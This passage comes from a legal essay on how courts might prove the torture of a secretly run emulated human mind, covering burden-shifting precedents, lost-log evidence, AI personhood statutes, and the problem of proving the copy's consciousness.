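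The European Court of Human Rights' *El-Masri v. the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012) was harder, because the government denied that anything had happened. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that Macedonian agents had held him in a hotel for 23 days and then handed him to the CIA, which flew him to a prison in Afghanistan. He had told the same detailed story for years, and outside evidence supported it:

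- Flight logs put a jet at Skopje airport on the right evening, bound for Baghdad and Kabul. The airport authorities later confirmed that it had arrived empty and left with one passenger.
- Tests on his hair showed that he had spent time in South Asia and had gone without enough food.
- Geological records matched the minor earthquakes he remembered from his cell.
- Another former prisoner recognised his sketches of the Afghan prison.
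- The man who had been interior minister at the time confirmed the detention and the handover in a written statement.

The Court treated this as prima facie evidence, meaning enough to call for an answer, and shifted the burden to the government. The government gave no convincing explanation and did not produce the ministry documents that the former minister had mentioned. The Court drew inferences from that conduct, but only after El-Masri had already proved a great deal, and it found the allegations proved beyond reasonable doubt.

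Judges still disagree about how readily the burden of proof should shift. Strasbourg Observers (2023), a blog on the Court's work, describes a dissent by Judge Gnatovskyy, who thought his colleagues should have shifted it because the authorities alone knew what had happened. In another case at the European Court of Human Rights, dissenting judges accepted the rule for injuries in custody, but not where national investigations and courts had already cleared the police. The agency would surely make the same argument if its own inquiry had cleared the officer. *Salman* suggests that the argument should fail if the inquiry relied on a log the agency could have rewritten. In that case, a Turkish court had acquitted the policemen, but the acquittal did not protect the state because the court had relied on the defective autopsy.

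### Abuse organised so that no evidence remains

On 12 September 1981, armed men in plain clothes, using a car without number plates, seized a student named Manfredo Velásquez from a car park in the Honduran capital. He never reappeared, and the authorities denied holding him. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights asked for proof that the government carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances, and that this disappearance was part of it.

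Witnesses and press reports established the practice of disappearances. Between 100 and 150 people disappeared from 1981 to 1984, mostly in the same way, and some were later found in the custody of authorities who had denied holding them. Velásquez's case fitted the pattern because officials considered his activities dangerous and his kidnappers used the usual methods.

The Court held that a state cannot defend itself by pointing to the complainant's lack of evidence when nobody can get that evidence without the state's cooperation. It added that the state's silence or evasive answers may count as an admission unless the record indicates otherwise. It required proof convincing enough for so serious a charge, but did not adopt the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt".

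Proof of a practice does not establish the details of a particular case. The Court found that the kidnappers tortured their victims, but the only facts it listed as proven about Velásquez himself were his kidnapping, disappearance and presumed death. If several emulated people proved that the agency secretly interrogated copies, the surviving woman could use the pattern to show that it probably ran a copy of her too, but she would learn less from it about what those 300 days were like.

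The Committee against Torture has a rule for complainants who cannot obtain documents, but it concerns people whom a state wants to send to another country. Under General Comment No. 4 (United Nations, 2021), the complainant must first present an arguable case that she faces a foreseeable, present, personal and real risk of torture there. The Committee's *General Comment 1* (1998), which No. 4 replaced, explained that an arguable case has enough factual basis to require a response from the state. If she shows that she cannot obtain documents about her allegation, or if the state has deprived her of her liberty, the burden reverses and the state must investigate and verify her information. The Committee may also give her the benefit of the doubt, as a precaution against irreparable harm.

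That precaution makes more sense for a future danger than for a finding about the past, so the rule does not directly cover the woman's complaint. The rule would matter if the agency planned to send her snapshot to a foreign security service that tortures prisoners. The person who woke up on the foreign server would face the danger the rule exists to prevent, though the agency might say that it was removing nobody because the woman would stay where she was.

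The burden can also shift if a state uses statements obtained by torture as evidence in court. Article 15 of the Convention against Torture excludes such statements. According to Atlas of Torture, an online resource on the Convention, a state must examine whether a statement was obtained by torture once there is prima facie evidence that it was, and the Committee may find a breach if the state neither refutes the allegation nor gives any specific information about it. Suppose the agency prosecuted the surviving woman and offered the copy's typed answers as evidence. It would then have to say where the answers came from, and so admit that it had run a copy of her.

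### What would count as a first showing on a server

The comparison in *Salman* between a prisoner before and after custody does not help the surviving woman, because the officer did nothing to her. The European Court also shifts the burden of proof when somebody enters a place under official control and nobody sees her again. But the copy's separate life began on the server, so nobody saw her enter it, and nobody reported her missing, because a woman with her name and memories was there on Monday.

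El-Masri's approach suits her better. The agency restored her, which proves that it held her snapshot. Electricity or network records might show that its servers were unusually busy from Friday to Monday. Someone may have used her passphrase afterwards. The anonymous message would help if it contained details that only an insider could know. An unsupported message should not be enough, because anyone can write one. The former Macedonian minister signed his statement, so investigators should try to find the sender and offer protection.

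If she could show most of this, the agency should have to say what its servers were doing, but only for the machines and hours that her evidence points to. It could fairly object to a broader rule, because it could not prove that no copy of her ever ran anywhere. If the servers in question were running a weather forecast, the agency can produce the forecast, the job records and the staff who ordered it.

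It would also have to be clear that the copy was in custody, or in something close enough to it. In *Salman*, the Court gave custody as an example of events within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, and a host knows and controls more than any jailer because its machine computes the person's every moment. But it would be strange to call everyone who lives on a rented server a prisoner. Two practical tests would be whether the emulated person can contact people outside without the operator's permission and whether she can have herself moved to another host. The copy could do neither, so she was in custody.

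The surviving woman may be able to do both, in which case she is more like a patient in a state hospital. If something happened to her there that only the agency's records could explain, the reason for shifting the burden would still apply, whatever the law called her situation.

If a private company had run the copy for its own purposes, these rules would not apply to it directly, because human rights courts hear complaints against states. She could complain that the state failed to protect the copy or to investigate. She would have to rely on national law and its ordinary burdens of proof in a case against the company.

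### What missing records prove

A gap in a log may have an innocent cause. Suppose that the agency loses the log of an ordinary weekend once in 200 weekends, and that an officer who had secretly interrogated a copy would remove the log 60% of the time. The gap is then 120 times as likely after an interrogation as without one. If the court had no other evidence and put the chance of an interrogation at 1 in 1,000, the gap would raise it only to about 11%. If outside evidence had already raised the chance to 10%, the same gap would raise it to about 93%. This is a good reason for courts to require some outside evidence before they infer much from a missing log.

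The strength of the inference also depends on how well the innocent explanation survives a check.

| What investigators find | Innocent explanation to check | What would strengthen the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Logging was off all weekend | Maintenance or a full disk | Only one server lost its log, and nobody had requested maintenance |
| A deleted copy | Routine removal of unused snapshots | The copy had been running, and someone also wiped the backups |
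| The woman came back from an old snapshot | A hardware fault damaged the recent ones | A newer, undamaged snapshot was available |
| The agency has a log but withholds it | It contains other people's secrets | The agency refuses to show it even to the judge in private |

The deleted copy is the closest case to a death in custody. If investigators can prove that she ran, her starting snapshot shows her exact condition on Friday, which is better evidence of earlier health than the widow had in *Salman*. The agency should then have to explain why she no longer exists. Deleting a stored snapshot that had never run is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing, and privacy law might even require it.

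Concealment shows that there was something to hide, but it may not have been torture. An officer may also hide an unauthorised experiment or a private business on the agency's servers. When Macedonia failed to explain itself, the European Court of Human Rights could accept El-Masri's account because he was able to describe what had happened to him. The surviving woman remembers nothing, so she can offer only what the message and the outside records contain. If the message describes months of isolation and the agency withholds a log that would settle the matter, a court could reasonably accept the description. If the message reports only that a copy ran, the court could find secret detention and perhaps nothing more. In another case at the European Court, judges dissented because the majority had found against a state while admitting that it could not establish "the complete picture".

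An inference from silence also works only for facts the silent party knows. The agency knows what it ran, but it has no hidden record of whether software can feel, so its refusal to cooperate should not count as evidence on that question.

### How American civil courts treat lost data

If the surviving woman could sue the agency in a US federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure would govern the loss of electronic records. Before imposing sanctions, a judge must find that the party should have preserved the data because it was engaged in litigation or anticipated it, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that further discovery cannot restore or replace the data (Grimm, 2015). The duty to preserve data comes from the common law rather than the rule.

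If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records. The heaviest sanctions require a finding that the party intended to keep the data from its opponent. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost data was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to presume it, or decide the whole case against that party. The committee that drafted the rule wanted a single standard because federal courts had come to apply very different ones, according to its note, which e-Discovery Team reproduces.

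The officer deleted the copy on Monday, before anyone had complained, so the judge would have to decide whether the agency already anticipated a lawsuit. Someone who interrogates a person in secret has good reason to expect a lawsuit if the secret gets out. The officer would presumably reply that he was freeing up storage and did not expect one.

The agency might also argue that no evidence was permanently lost, because a replay could regenerate all of it. A judge should not accept a replay as a replacement, since it could put someone through the 300 days again.

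Ward and Smith's *Spoiler Alert* points out two further gaps in the rule. It does not cover physical objects, so some courts might apply a different standard if the officer smashed the server instead of wiping it. It is also unclear whether a judge may punish an attempt to destroy data that fails because a third party kept a copy. An officer who deleted the log without knowing that an outside service had a copy might therefore escape sanctions under this rule, even though his attempt is evidence of what he wanted to hide.

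Rule 37(e) is more lenient than *El-Masri* toward a party that lost records. The European Court drew its inferences from the government's failure to produce or explain the ministry's documents, without asking why they were missing from the case. Requiring proof of intent is reasonable between two companies that both occasionally lose emails, but less so when one side is a state agency that controls every record of what it did to a prisoner. If the copy was a person, the officer killed the main witness by deleting her, and treating that as lost data badly understates it.

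### Why the officer keeps the presumption of innocence

None of these shifts in the burden of proof would help a prosecutor convict the officer. The Inter-American Court states that it could not have treated silence as an admission under criminal law. The difference between a state's responsibility and an individual's guilt decided the outcome in *Salman*. Prosecutors charged every officer known to have had contact with the prisoner but had no evidence of which one had hurt him, and the trial court acquitted them all, although the state was responsible whichever officer did it.

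A criminal court may still draw conclusions from what a defendant did. The Irish case *O'Leary v Attorney General* helps show how far it can go. The plaintiff claimed that two statutes forced accused people to disprove their own guilt. Mr Justice Costello rejected the claim, but he held that the Irish constitution protects the presumption of innocence. He distinguished the legal burden of proving guilt, which stays with the prosecution throughout the trial, from an evidential burden, which arises when some fact raises a case that the defendant would be wise to answer.

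If someone switched off the log with a key that only the officer carried, a jury could treat that as evidence against him, and he might want to explain it. But a law that presumed him guilty of torture because the log was missing would go too far. It would be especially unfair if the agency had lost the log, since a junior officer cannot make his employer keep records, and his superiors may have removed the log to protect themselves.

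### A duty to keep the log

Legislators could avoid part of the problem by making it an offence to run an emulated person without a log. The International Convention for the Protection of All Persons from Enforced Disappearance, adopted in 2006, offers a precedent. It requires states to keep registers of the people they detain and to punish officials who fail to record a detention. It defines enforced disappearance as a deprivation of liberty by the state or with its support, followed by a refusal to acknowledge it or concealment of the person's fate. If the law counts emulated people as persons, an agency's conduct fits that definition well when it isolates a secret copy, deletes it and denies that it existed.

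The prosecutor would have to prove that the officer ran an emulation and kept no proper log, but not what he did to the copy. If the statute defined an emulation by technical features, such as a minimum number of simulated human neurons, she would not have to prove that it could feel anything either. The officer would keep the presumption of innocence, because the prosecution would still carry the whole burden of proof for this smaller offence.

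The penalty for failing to log is hard to set. Suppose that torture carries 20 years in prison, and that a torturer has an 80% chance of conviction if the log exists and a 10% chance if it does not. His expected sentence is 16 years with the log and two without it. The logging offence would have to carry more than 14 years to deter him from switching off the log, even if he were certain to be convicted of it. That would be far too harsh for a technician who forgot to renew a software licence. The law would need a modest penalty for carelessness and a severe one for deliberately hiding a run. An agency that failed to log should also face the presumption against it in any civil or human rights case.

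A full log is itself dangerous. It would contain everything an emulated person saw, heard and wrote, which is closer surveillance than any government has managed with biological citizens. Anyone who held both the log and a starting snapshot could also recreate any moment of her life, including the worst ones.

A much smaller log would provide most of the benefit. It would record which snapshot ran, when, at what speed and in how many copies, with hashes of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. At one 200-byte entry a minute, it would take up about 105 megabytes per person per year. In the invented case, it would have revealed the secret copy, the 300 days and the deletion, but not what the officer typed. The inputs could stay encrypted under a key held by the emulated person or her lawyer. A secret copy would have no lawyer, so the software should encrypt its inputs with a key that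 an outside body issued when the original first registered.

Even the thin log would reduce privacy, because it would show when someone pauses herself or makes a copy, and she may have personal reasons for either. An outside body could limit this loss considerably by keeping only hashes and opening the entries only on a court order or at her request.

The duty should not extend to snapshots. Each one would be useful to an investigator, but it is also a person whom anyone with access could start and torture, and a law that made every host store them would create an enormous number of potential victims. Some emulated people will also want their old snapshots destroyed for that reason. As an exception, after a credible complaint, a court could order the host to preserve particular snapshots for a fixed time, encrypted, with the key divided between the court and the victim's representative so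 that neither could start her without the other.

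## Deciding the case while it is uncertain whether the victim could feel

Even if the agency hands over a complete log, outside timestamps confirm it, and engineers find the emulation faithful, the court still has to decide whether the copy felt anything. Experts will disagree about that however good the log is. A legal system could make the accusing side, here the surviving woman's, prove consciousness in every case, presume it, settle the question by statute, or change the offence so that nobody has to prove consciousness.

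### Three probabilities multiplied

In an invented example, the court is 97% sure that the events happened as the log records them, and 95% sure that they caused severe suffering if the copy was conscious. After hearing the experts, it puts the chance that she was conscious at 70%. The chance that all three are true is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 65%.

That is enough for "more likely than not" but far from "beyond reasonable doubt". The 90% figure is only a stand-in for the criminal standard, because judges generally refuse to put a number on it.

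| Chance that she was conscious | Chance that all three are true | Above 50%? | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | No | No |
| 70% | 65% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 83% | Yes | No |
| 98% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 92% | Yes | Yes |

A better log would hardly help, because even if nobody could question the events, the 65% would rise only to about 67%. To reach 90%, the court would have to be about 98% sure that the copy was conscious. The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a median probability of only 88% to the weaker claim that some brain simulation could be conscious in principle.

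### Why courts do not multiply

Courts usually decide each element of a claim separately instead of multiplying the probabilities together, so a claimant can win even if it is likely that at least one element is false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this mismatch, now known as the conjunction problem, to argue that legal proof is not a matter of ordinary probability. Multiplying would also make a wrong harder to prove just because lawyers had defined it in more parts. A claimant with four independent elements to prove would need about 84% on each for the combined probability to exceed 50%.

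In the invented case, it makes almost no difference whether the court judges the elements one at a time or multiplies their probabilities. A criminal court would have to acquit either way, because a 70% chance of consciousness alone leaves a reasonable doubt, and a civil court would find for the woman under both methods. The methods give different answers only if the chance of consciousness is between 50% and 54%, where each element is more likely than not but their product is below 50%.

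Some scholars think jurors compare whole stories and choose the one that best explains the evidence. This approach doesn't help the prosecutor either. She says the officer tortured a person, and the officer says he ran a program that behaved like a person but felt nothing. The log fits both stories equally well, so the jurors would have to choose between them based on the experts' evidence about consciousness.

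### Proving consciousness every time

New York courts already require proof that an injured person was conscious before they award damages for pain. In *McDougald v Garber*, which reached the Court of Appeals in 1989, Emma McDougald was deprived of oxygen during a Caesarean section at 31 and never came out of a coma. Her lawyers said her responses to certain stimuli showed awareness, and the doctors' lawyers said she could feel nothing. The jury awarded her about $9.7 million, including $1 million for conscious pain and suffering. The trial judge had told jurors that they could also compensate her for losing the pleasures of life, whether or not she knew she had lost them.

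The appeal judges voted five to two to order a new trial on these damages, but left in place the awards for her care and lost earnings. They reasoned that money for lost enjoyment serves no purpose if the injured person cannot be aware of the loss. They required only "some level of awareness" and refused to distinguish degrees of it, because they thought a more complex test would only lead to more speculation.

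The injured side has to prove that the victim was aware. In *Cummins v. County of Onondaga* (1994), a driver had drowned after her car overturned into a pond, and a jury had awarded $400,000 for her pain and suffering. The New York Court of Appeals agreed that the award could not stand. Police had found her still belted in, with no scratch marks to suggest a struggle, and when asked whether she had been conscious in the water, the medical expert answered, "I can't say". Courts still apply the rule. New York Appellate Digest's *The Jury Was Instructed on the Criteria for Conscious Pain and Suffering* (2021) reports that an appeal court vacated a $2.5 million award against a nursing home because the judge had not first determined that the plaintiff had some cognitive awareness.

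The best argument for applying this rule to emulations is that it treats them like everyone else. It needs no new law, and it allows punishment or compensation only when somebody was hurt. The proof can also be circumstantial. The judges in *Cummins* recalled an earlier case in which a murderer had bound and gagged his victim, which he would hardly have done if she had been unconscious. A prosecutor could similarly argue that the officer would not have cut the emulation off from all company if it could not miss company. But the binding and gagging showed only that the victim was awake. Nobody doubted that a woman who is awake can feel, whereas the officer doubts that running software can.

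The main objection to the rule is that no evidence about a particular emulation can settle whether it could feel, whereas Mrs McDougald's awareness depended on facts about her that better medical evidence might have established. The doubt is the same for every emulation, yet two juries could hear the same experts on two copies made from the same snapshot and give opposite verdicts. The rule also gives operators a bad incentive. The New York judges admitted that under their approach a victim with a worse brain injury may receive less money. An operator could exploit the rule by choosing ordinary servers over neuromorphic ones, because according to integrated information theory an emulation on ordinary servers cannot feel.

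In the invented case, a probability of 70% could be enough for a claim on the copy's behalf to succeed, if the law lets anyone bring one, but the officer would be acquitted of torture. The agency would find it hard to end the claim before trial. Under the New York case *Greehy v County of Suffolk*, a claimant has to prove conscious pain at trial, but a defendant seeking dismissal before then must first produce evidence against it.

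### Presuming that a faithful copy feels

*Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how people should treat virtual animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* explains that he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. He would therefore assume that an emulated mouse may be as conscious as a living one, and give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. He would make the same assumption about emulated people, even if some doubt remained about whether they feel.

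Sandberg offers this as a guide to conduct. A legislature could turn it into a legal presumption. Once engineers had shown that an emulation was faithful, the court would assume that she could feel what the original could, unless the operator disproved it.

There is a good argument for such a rule. Judges assume that a human complainant can feel because she is like them, and a faithful emulation is like them in everything except what she is made of. The rule would also place the burden on the person who chose to isolate her without knowing whether it would hurt.

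However, the officer could never meet that burden, because nobody has a test that shows software to be unfeeling. The presumption would therefore be conclusive in practice, and he would go to prison because the law had taken one side of an open philosophical dispute. A researcher who follows Sandberg's advice only has to give some virtual painkillers, whereas a defendant who loses because of the presumption could spend 20 years in prison.

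The driver's family in *Cummins v. County of Onondaga* asked for a much milder presumption. She had been conscious at the wheel, so they wanted the court to presume that she stayed conscious after the crash. The lower court refused, because the county would then have had to prove that she was unconscious. The higher court left the point open. A lawyer for an emulated woman might try the same argument, since the original was conscious before the scan. But this presumption lasts only as long as the condition usually would, and nobody knows what is usual for a mind that has moved to a server.

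A legislature could instead require the officer only to raise a real doubt, after which the prosecutor would have to prove consciousness in full. Calling one expert on integrated information theory would be enough to raise that doubt, and the prosecutor would again have only a 70% probability that the victim was conscious. The presumption would therefore be enough to win the civil case against the agency, but in a criminal trial the stronger version would be unfair and this weaker version would not help the prosecutor.

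The rule would also have to cover imperfect copies, because crude emulations may suffer too, and an operator could escape a rule limited to faithful ones by lowering the quality of the run. The court should therefore test the snapshot the operator started from and the software he had available, and ignore any damage he did afterwards.

### Settling the question by statute

Some American legislators have moved in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills against AI personhood or consciousness in 12 states since 2022, and enacted laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. None of the laws was written with emulated people in mind. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) reports that the sponsor of Idaho's law warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. He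 also reports that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person".

Whether these laws would apply to an emulated woman depends on their wording. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to "artificial intelligence" and "inanimate objects" without defining either. She could argue that her intelligence is a copy of a natural one, and that an object which pleads for company is not inanimate. The section is among the rules on who can be a party to a civil case, so its most obvious effect would be to stop her suing. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and other public bodies from recognising legal personhood in eleven things, including artificial intelligence and inanimate objects. It also leaves "artificial intelligence" undefined, but it defines a human being as a member of the species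 *Homo sapiens*, and the agency would say that a program belongs to no species.

Tennessee's law gives her much less room to argue that she is a person. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the state's code no longer counts a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine as a "person". An emulation is a software program, so this wording would exclude her. The law firm Orrick summarises the companion bill as excluding artificial intelligence from "person", "human being", "life" and "natural person". Under that wording, she could still argue that she is not artificial intelligence.

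None of those provisions mentions feeling. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. The bill defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning or problem solving, and produce outputs by computation. Every working emulation of a human brain would fit that definition. Missouri's *HB 1746* contains a similar declaration. The Ohio bill was still in a House committee in April 2026.

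If the Ohio bill became law and the case arose there, a state court would have to treat the copy as unable to feel, whatever the evidence, and both the prosecution and the civil claim would probably fail. In Utah or Tennessee, the copy might not count as a person, and the definition of torture requires the victim to be one. Either state's legislature could still make it a crime to mistreat her, as states already do for dogs, which are not persons either. A country that has ratified the Convention against Torture cannot excuse a breach by citing its own law, but an international body would still have to decide whether the word "person" in the treaty covers her.

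The Ohio bill makes an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm the system causes. The sponsors reasonably want to stop companies from blaming their software, but that doesn't require declaring that the system feels nothing. The law can hold a dog's owner liable when the dog bites someone and still forbid him to torture it.

There is also a respectable general argument for deciding the matter by statute. It is a question of values how much risk of punishing harmless acts a society should accept, and elected legislators are better placed to answer it than a jury choosing between theories of consciousness. Under a statute, every court applies the same rule, and operators know in advance what they may do.

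The objection to these laws is that a vote cannot change what the copy felt. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) compares them with legal definitions of death, which work because scientists broadly agree on the underlying facts. None of the laws and bills it examined has an expiry date or a provision for scientific review. It suggests that such laws should lapse after ten years unless renewed, or that legislators should have to reconsider them if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has materially changed. A court may strike down Utah's law sooner. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional, and the case was pending in June 2026.

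Legislators could use the same power to protect emulated people. Liebman describes the dominant theory of legal personhood, under which a person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, including companies and ships. A statute could give rights to faithful emulations and make it a crime to treat one in a way that would cause severe suffering to the human she copies. The prosecutor would not have to prove anything about consciousness, so the 70% would drop out of the calculation, leaving 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. The legislature would be openly accepting that some of the people it punishes may have hurt nobody. Such a statute could apply only to acts committed after it took effect, so it could not be used against the officer unless it was already in force that Friday.

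### Counting mental damage as well as suffering

A court might also avoid the question of whether the copy could feel by looking at what the officer did to its mind. In his report to the UN Human Rights Council, Melzer concludes that objective mental harm alone can meet the requirement of severe mental suffering. He imagines interrogators who use drugs or hypnosis to suppress a victim's suffering, or her memory of it, while they destroy her identity or her ability to make her own decisions. If torture required felt suffering, they could escape the charge by suppressing it.

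Treaties offer some support for finding a violation without proof that the victim could feel. Article 2 of the Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture covers methods intended to obliterate a victim's personality or diminish her capacities, "even if they do not cause physical pain or mental anguish". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical or scientific experiments without consent and does not require the subject to suffer. The Convention against Torture is less clear. When the United States ratified that convention, it said it understood mental suffering as prolonged mental harm from certain causes, including procedures "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality". The Committee against Torture rejected that reading as too narrow but did not say whether such procedures are torture if the victim feels nothing.

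Experts can measure mental damage in an emulation without deciding whether it is conscious. They can test memory, planning and trust in other people, and compare any surviving snapshots. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation built from thousands of brain scans, whose makers want her to be obedient. The engineers erase her memory after she makes choices they dislike, and induce fear whenever she has a forbidden thought until she stops having it. A log could document each step. The dissenting judges in *McDougald* made a similar argument in tort. They compared the lost capacity to enjoy life with the loss of an eye or a limb, which is a loss whether or not the victim is aware of it.

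But Melzer's victims are human beings, who would have suffered without the drugs. If software cannot feel at all, the officer can argue that there was never a mind to harm, and that a corrupted spreadsheet has lost capacities too. A prosecutor could answer that the copy had memories, plans and relationships in every sense that anyone can test. The doubt about feeling would remain, but judges and legislators can decide whether such capacities deserve protection even without feeling.

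The approach suits Emma's case better than the invented one. No late snapshot of the copy survives, so the only sign of damage from the isolation would be a decline in her written replies. The deletion certainly destroyed her personality, but the Inter-American wording requires a method intended to do that, and the officer would say he only meant to free up storage or hide what he had done. The treaty also applies only in the Americas, and elsewhere Melzer's view may persuade a court but does not bind it. A human rights court might more readily find cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, since Melzer thinks deliberate mental harm almost always amounts to at least that.

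### Convicting the officer of an attempt

Suppose a man fires a gun into a bed where he believes his enemy is asleep, but the enemy died of a heart attack an hour earlier. The man has not committed murder, but many legal systems would convict him of attempted murder, because he did everything he could to kill and failed only because his enemy was already dead. If the doctors cannot agree on the time of death, a prosecutor charging attempted murder doesn't have to prove that the victim was alive, only that the man believed he was.

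The same reasoning would let a prosecutor charge the officer with attempted torture. She would have to prove what he did, his purpose, and his belief that the copy could suffer severely, but not that the belief was true. The Convention also requires states to punish attempts. Courts handle this kind of evidence every day. If the officer wrote to a colleague that the copy was "going out of her mind in there" and should have another month of it, a jury could be sure of his belief without hearing about theories of consciousness. Sandberg makes a related point about character when he says that pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one.

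The weakness of charging attempted torture is that the verdict depends on whether the defendant believed software can feel. An officer who sincerely thinks it feels nothing commits no attempt, even if the copy was in agony. Agencies would soon train their interrogators in sceptical theories and forbid remarks that suggest a copy can suffer. Many officers would probably be unsure, and thinking that the copy might feel pain is usually not enough for an attempt, which in most legal systems requires intention. An officer's choice of isolation as a method would not settle what he believed, because he could say he only expected the copy to act as if it hurt.

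The offence of attempted torture could also cover too much. A player who torments a video game character because he mistakenly thinks it can feel has done something unpleasant, but few people would want to imprison him for it. A sensible law would cover only targets that could reasonably be thought to feel, which plainly includes a faithful emulation of a human brain.

In the invented case, attempt is the best criminal charge under existing law if the officer's messages or statements show what he believed. Without that evidence, he will probably be acquitted of attempt too. A conviction would record only that he tried to torture someone, which would poorly describe 300 days of isolation if the copy did feel it.

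### Making the risk itself a crime

A legislature could punish the risk of causing suffering, so that the prosecutor need not prove that the victim was conscious or that the officer believed she was. Under drink-driving laws, similarly, a driver is guilty even if he gets home without hitting anyone. The offence might be to subject an emulation that the officer knows to be faithful, without a lawful reason, to treatment that would cause severe suffering in the human she copies. The prosecutor would have to prove the treatment, the emulation's fidelity and the officer's knowledge of it, and could do so with records, tests and ordinary testimony.

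The justification is precaution, as it was when Parliament protected octopuses and crabs. That law sends nobody to prison, but the stakes here are higher, and even a sceptic might accept the argument. Someone who gives the copy only a 10% chance of being conscious should still see a 10% chance that a conscious being spent 300 days in solitary confinement. That is an expected 30 days, twice the 15-day limit for human prisoners.

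Without a threshold, the same reasoning would cover almost any program. AI Frontiers notes that experts such as Jeff Sebo and Robert Long think AI systems might be conscious or become so, and a prosecutor could cite them against anyone who is rude to a chatbot. A criminal law has to draw a clear line. How faithfully a system copies a human brain is a reasonably clear one, because everyone agrees that the original could feel. For other systems, an expert body could publish a list and revise it as the evidence changes, and the offence would apply only to systems on the list at the time.

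Critics could fairly say that the offence might punish conduct that has never hurt anyone and never could. A drunk driver who hits no one has still created a real risk, because other drunk drivers do kill people. But if no software can feel, isolating emulations never carried any risk, even if it was reasonable to fear that it did. A supporter would reply that people have to act on the evidence they have, and that an official who risks what may be a person's sanity deserves punishment even if it later turns out that the software could not feel. I would doubt that reply only where taking the risk had a real benefit, such as testing a treatment for depression, so the law would need a licensing system for research.

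The officer would almost certainly be convicted if the offence had existed at the time. The penalty should be much lower than the one for torture, because the court has not found that anyone suffered. If the copy did suffer, the officer would be convicted of a lesser offence even though she was tortured.

### Which mistakes each decision can afford

An officer wrongly convicted here would differ from a bystander whom a witness misidentified, because he did everything the prosecutor says he did. The only doubt is whether the software could feel. His actions make him less sympathetic than the bystander, but they weren't torture if the software couldn't feel.

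According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means a court should convict only if it is at least ten-elevenths (about 91%) sure of guilt. A court that convicted the officer when it was 65% sure would be treating a wrongful conviction as less than twice as bad as letting a torturer go free.

Doubt about consciousness also means that courts could get every case wrong at once. Suppose 100 operators have each certainly isolated a faithful copy, and there is a 70% chance that such copies can feel. If the doubt were independent in each case, convicting all the operators would imprison about 30 innocent people. But the same doubt applies to every case, so there is a 70% chance that all 100 convictions are right and a 30% chance that all are wrong. Acquitting all the operators carries a 70% chance of freeing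 100 torturers. Operators who expect to be acquitted would have little reason to stop, and a single operator can run thousands of copies.

This is a good reason to create new offences, but not to lower the standard of proof for torture. If the legislature defines an offence in advance, the officer has fair warning and a court can convict on facts it can be sure of. A jury that relaxed "beyond reasonable doubt" to reach the same result would weaken the protection for every other defendant, including people accused of torturing human prisoners.

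A civil court can go further because its mistakes do less harm, and the harm is more evenly balanced between the parties. A wrong judgment either makes the agency pay the woman money it did not owe or leaves a victim without compensation. The court can reasonably presume that a faithful emulation can feel, especially when the defendant is a state agency that chose to run the copy. A judgment based on that presumption should not count as proof in the officer's trial. One court could correctly find the agency liable for the copy's suffering while another correctly acquits the officer of torture.

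A protective order, which stops suspected abuse while it is still going on, needs the lowest threshold of all. If someone had discovered the run on the Saturday, a judge could have ordered the agency to pause the copy and not delete her. The agency would have lost some computer time. The copy would have noticed nothing during the pause, and the judge could have lifted the order if the suspicion proved groundless. Even a 10% chance that she could feel should be enough to justify the order.

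The judge would also have to act quickly, because adjourning until the next morning could add two months to the copy's isolation. The judge should therefore order the pause before hearing the arguments about consciousness. If the agency has a good reason to keep the copy running, the judge could instead order the agency to slow her to normal speed and connect her to a lawyer.
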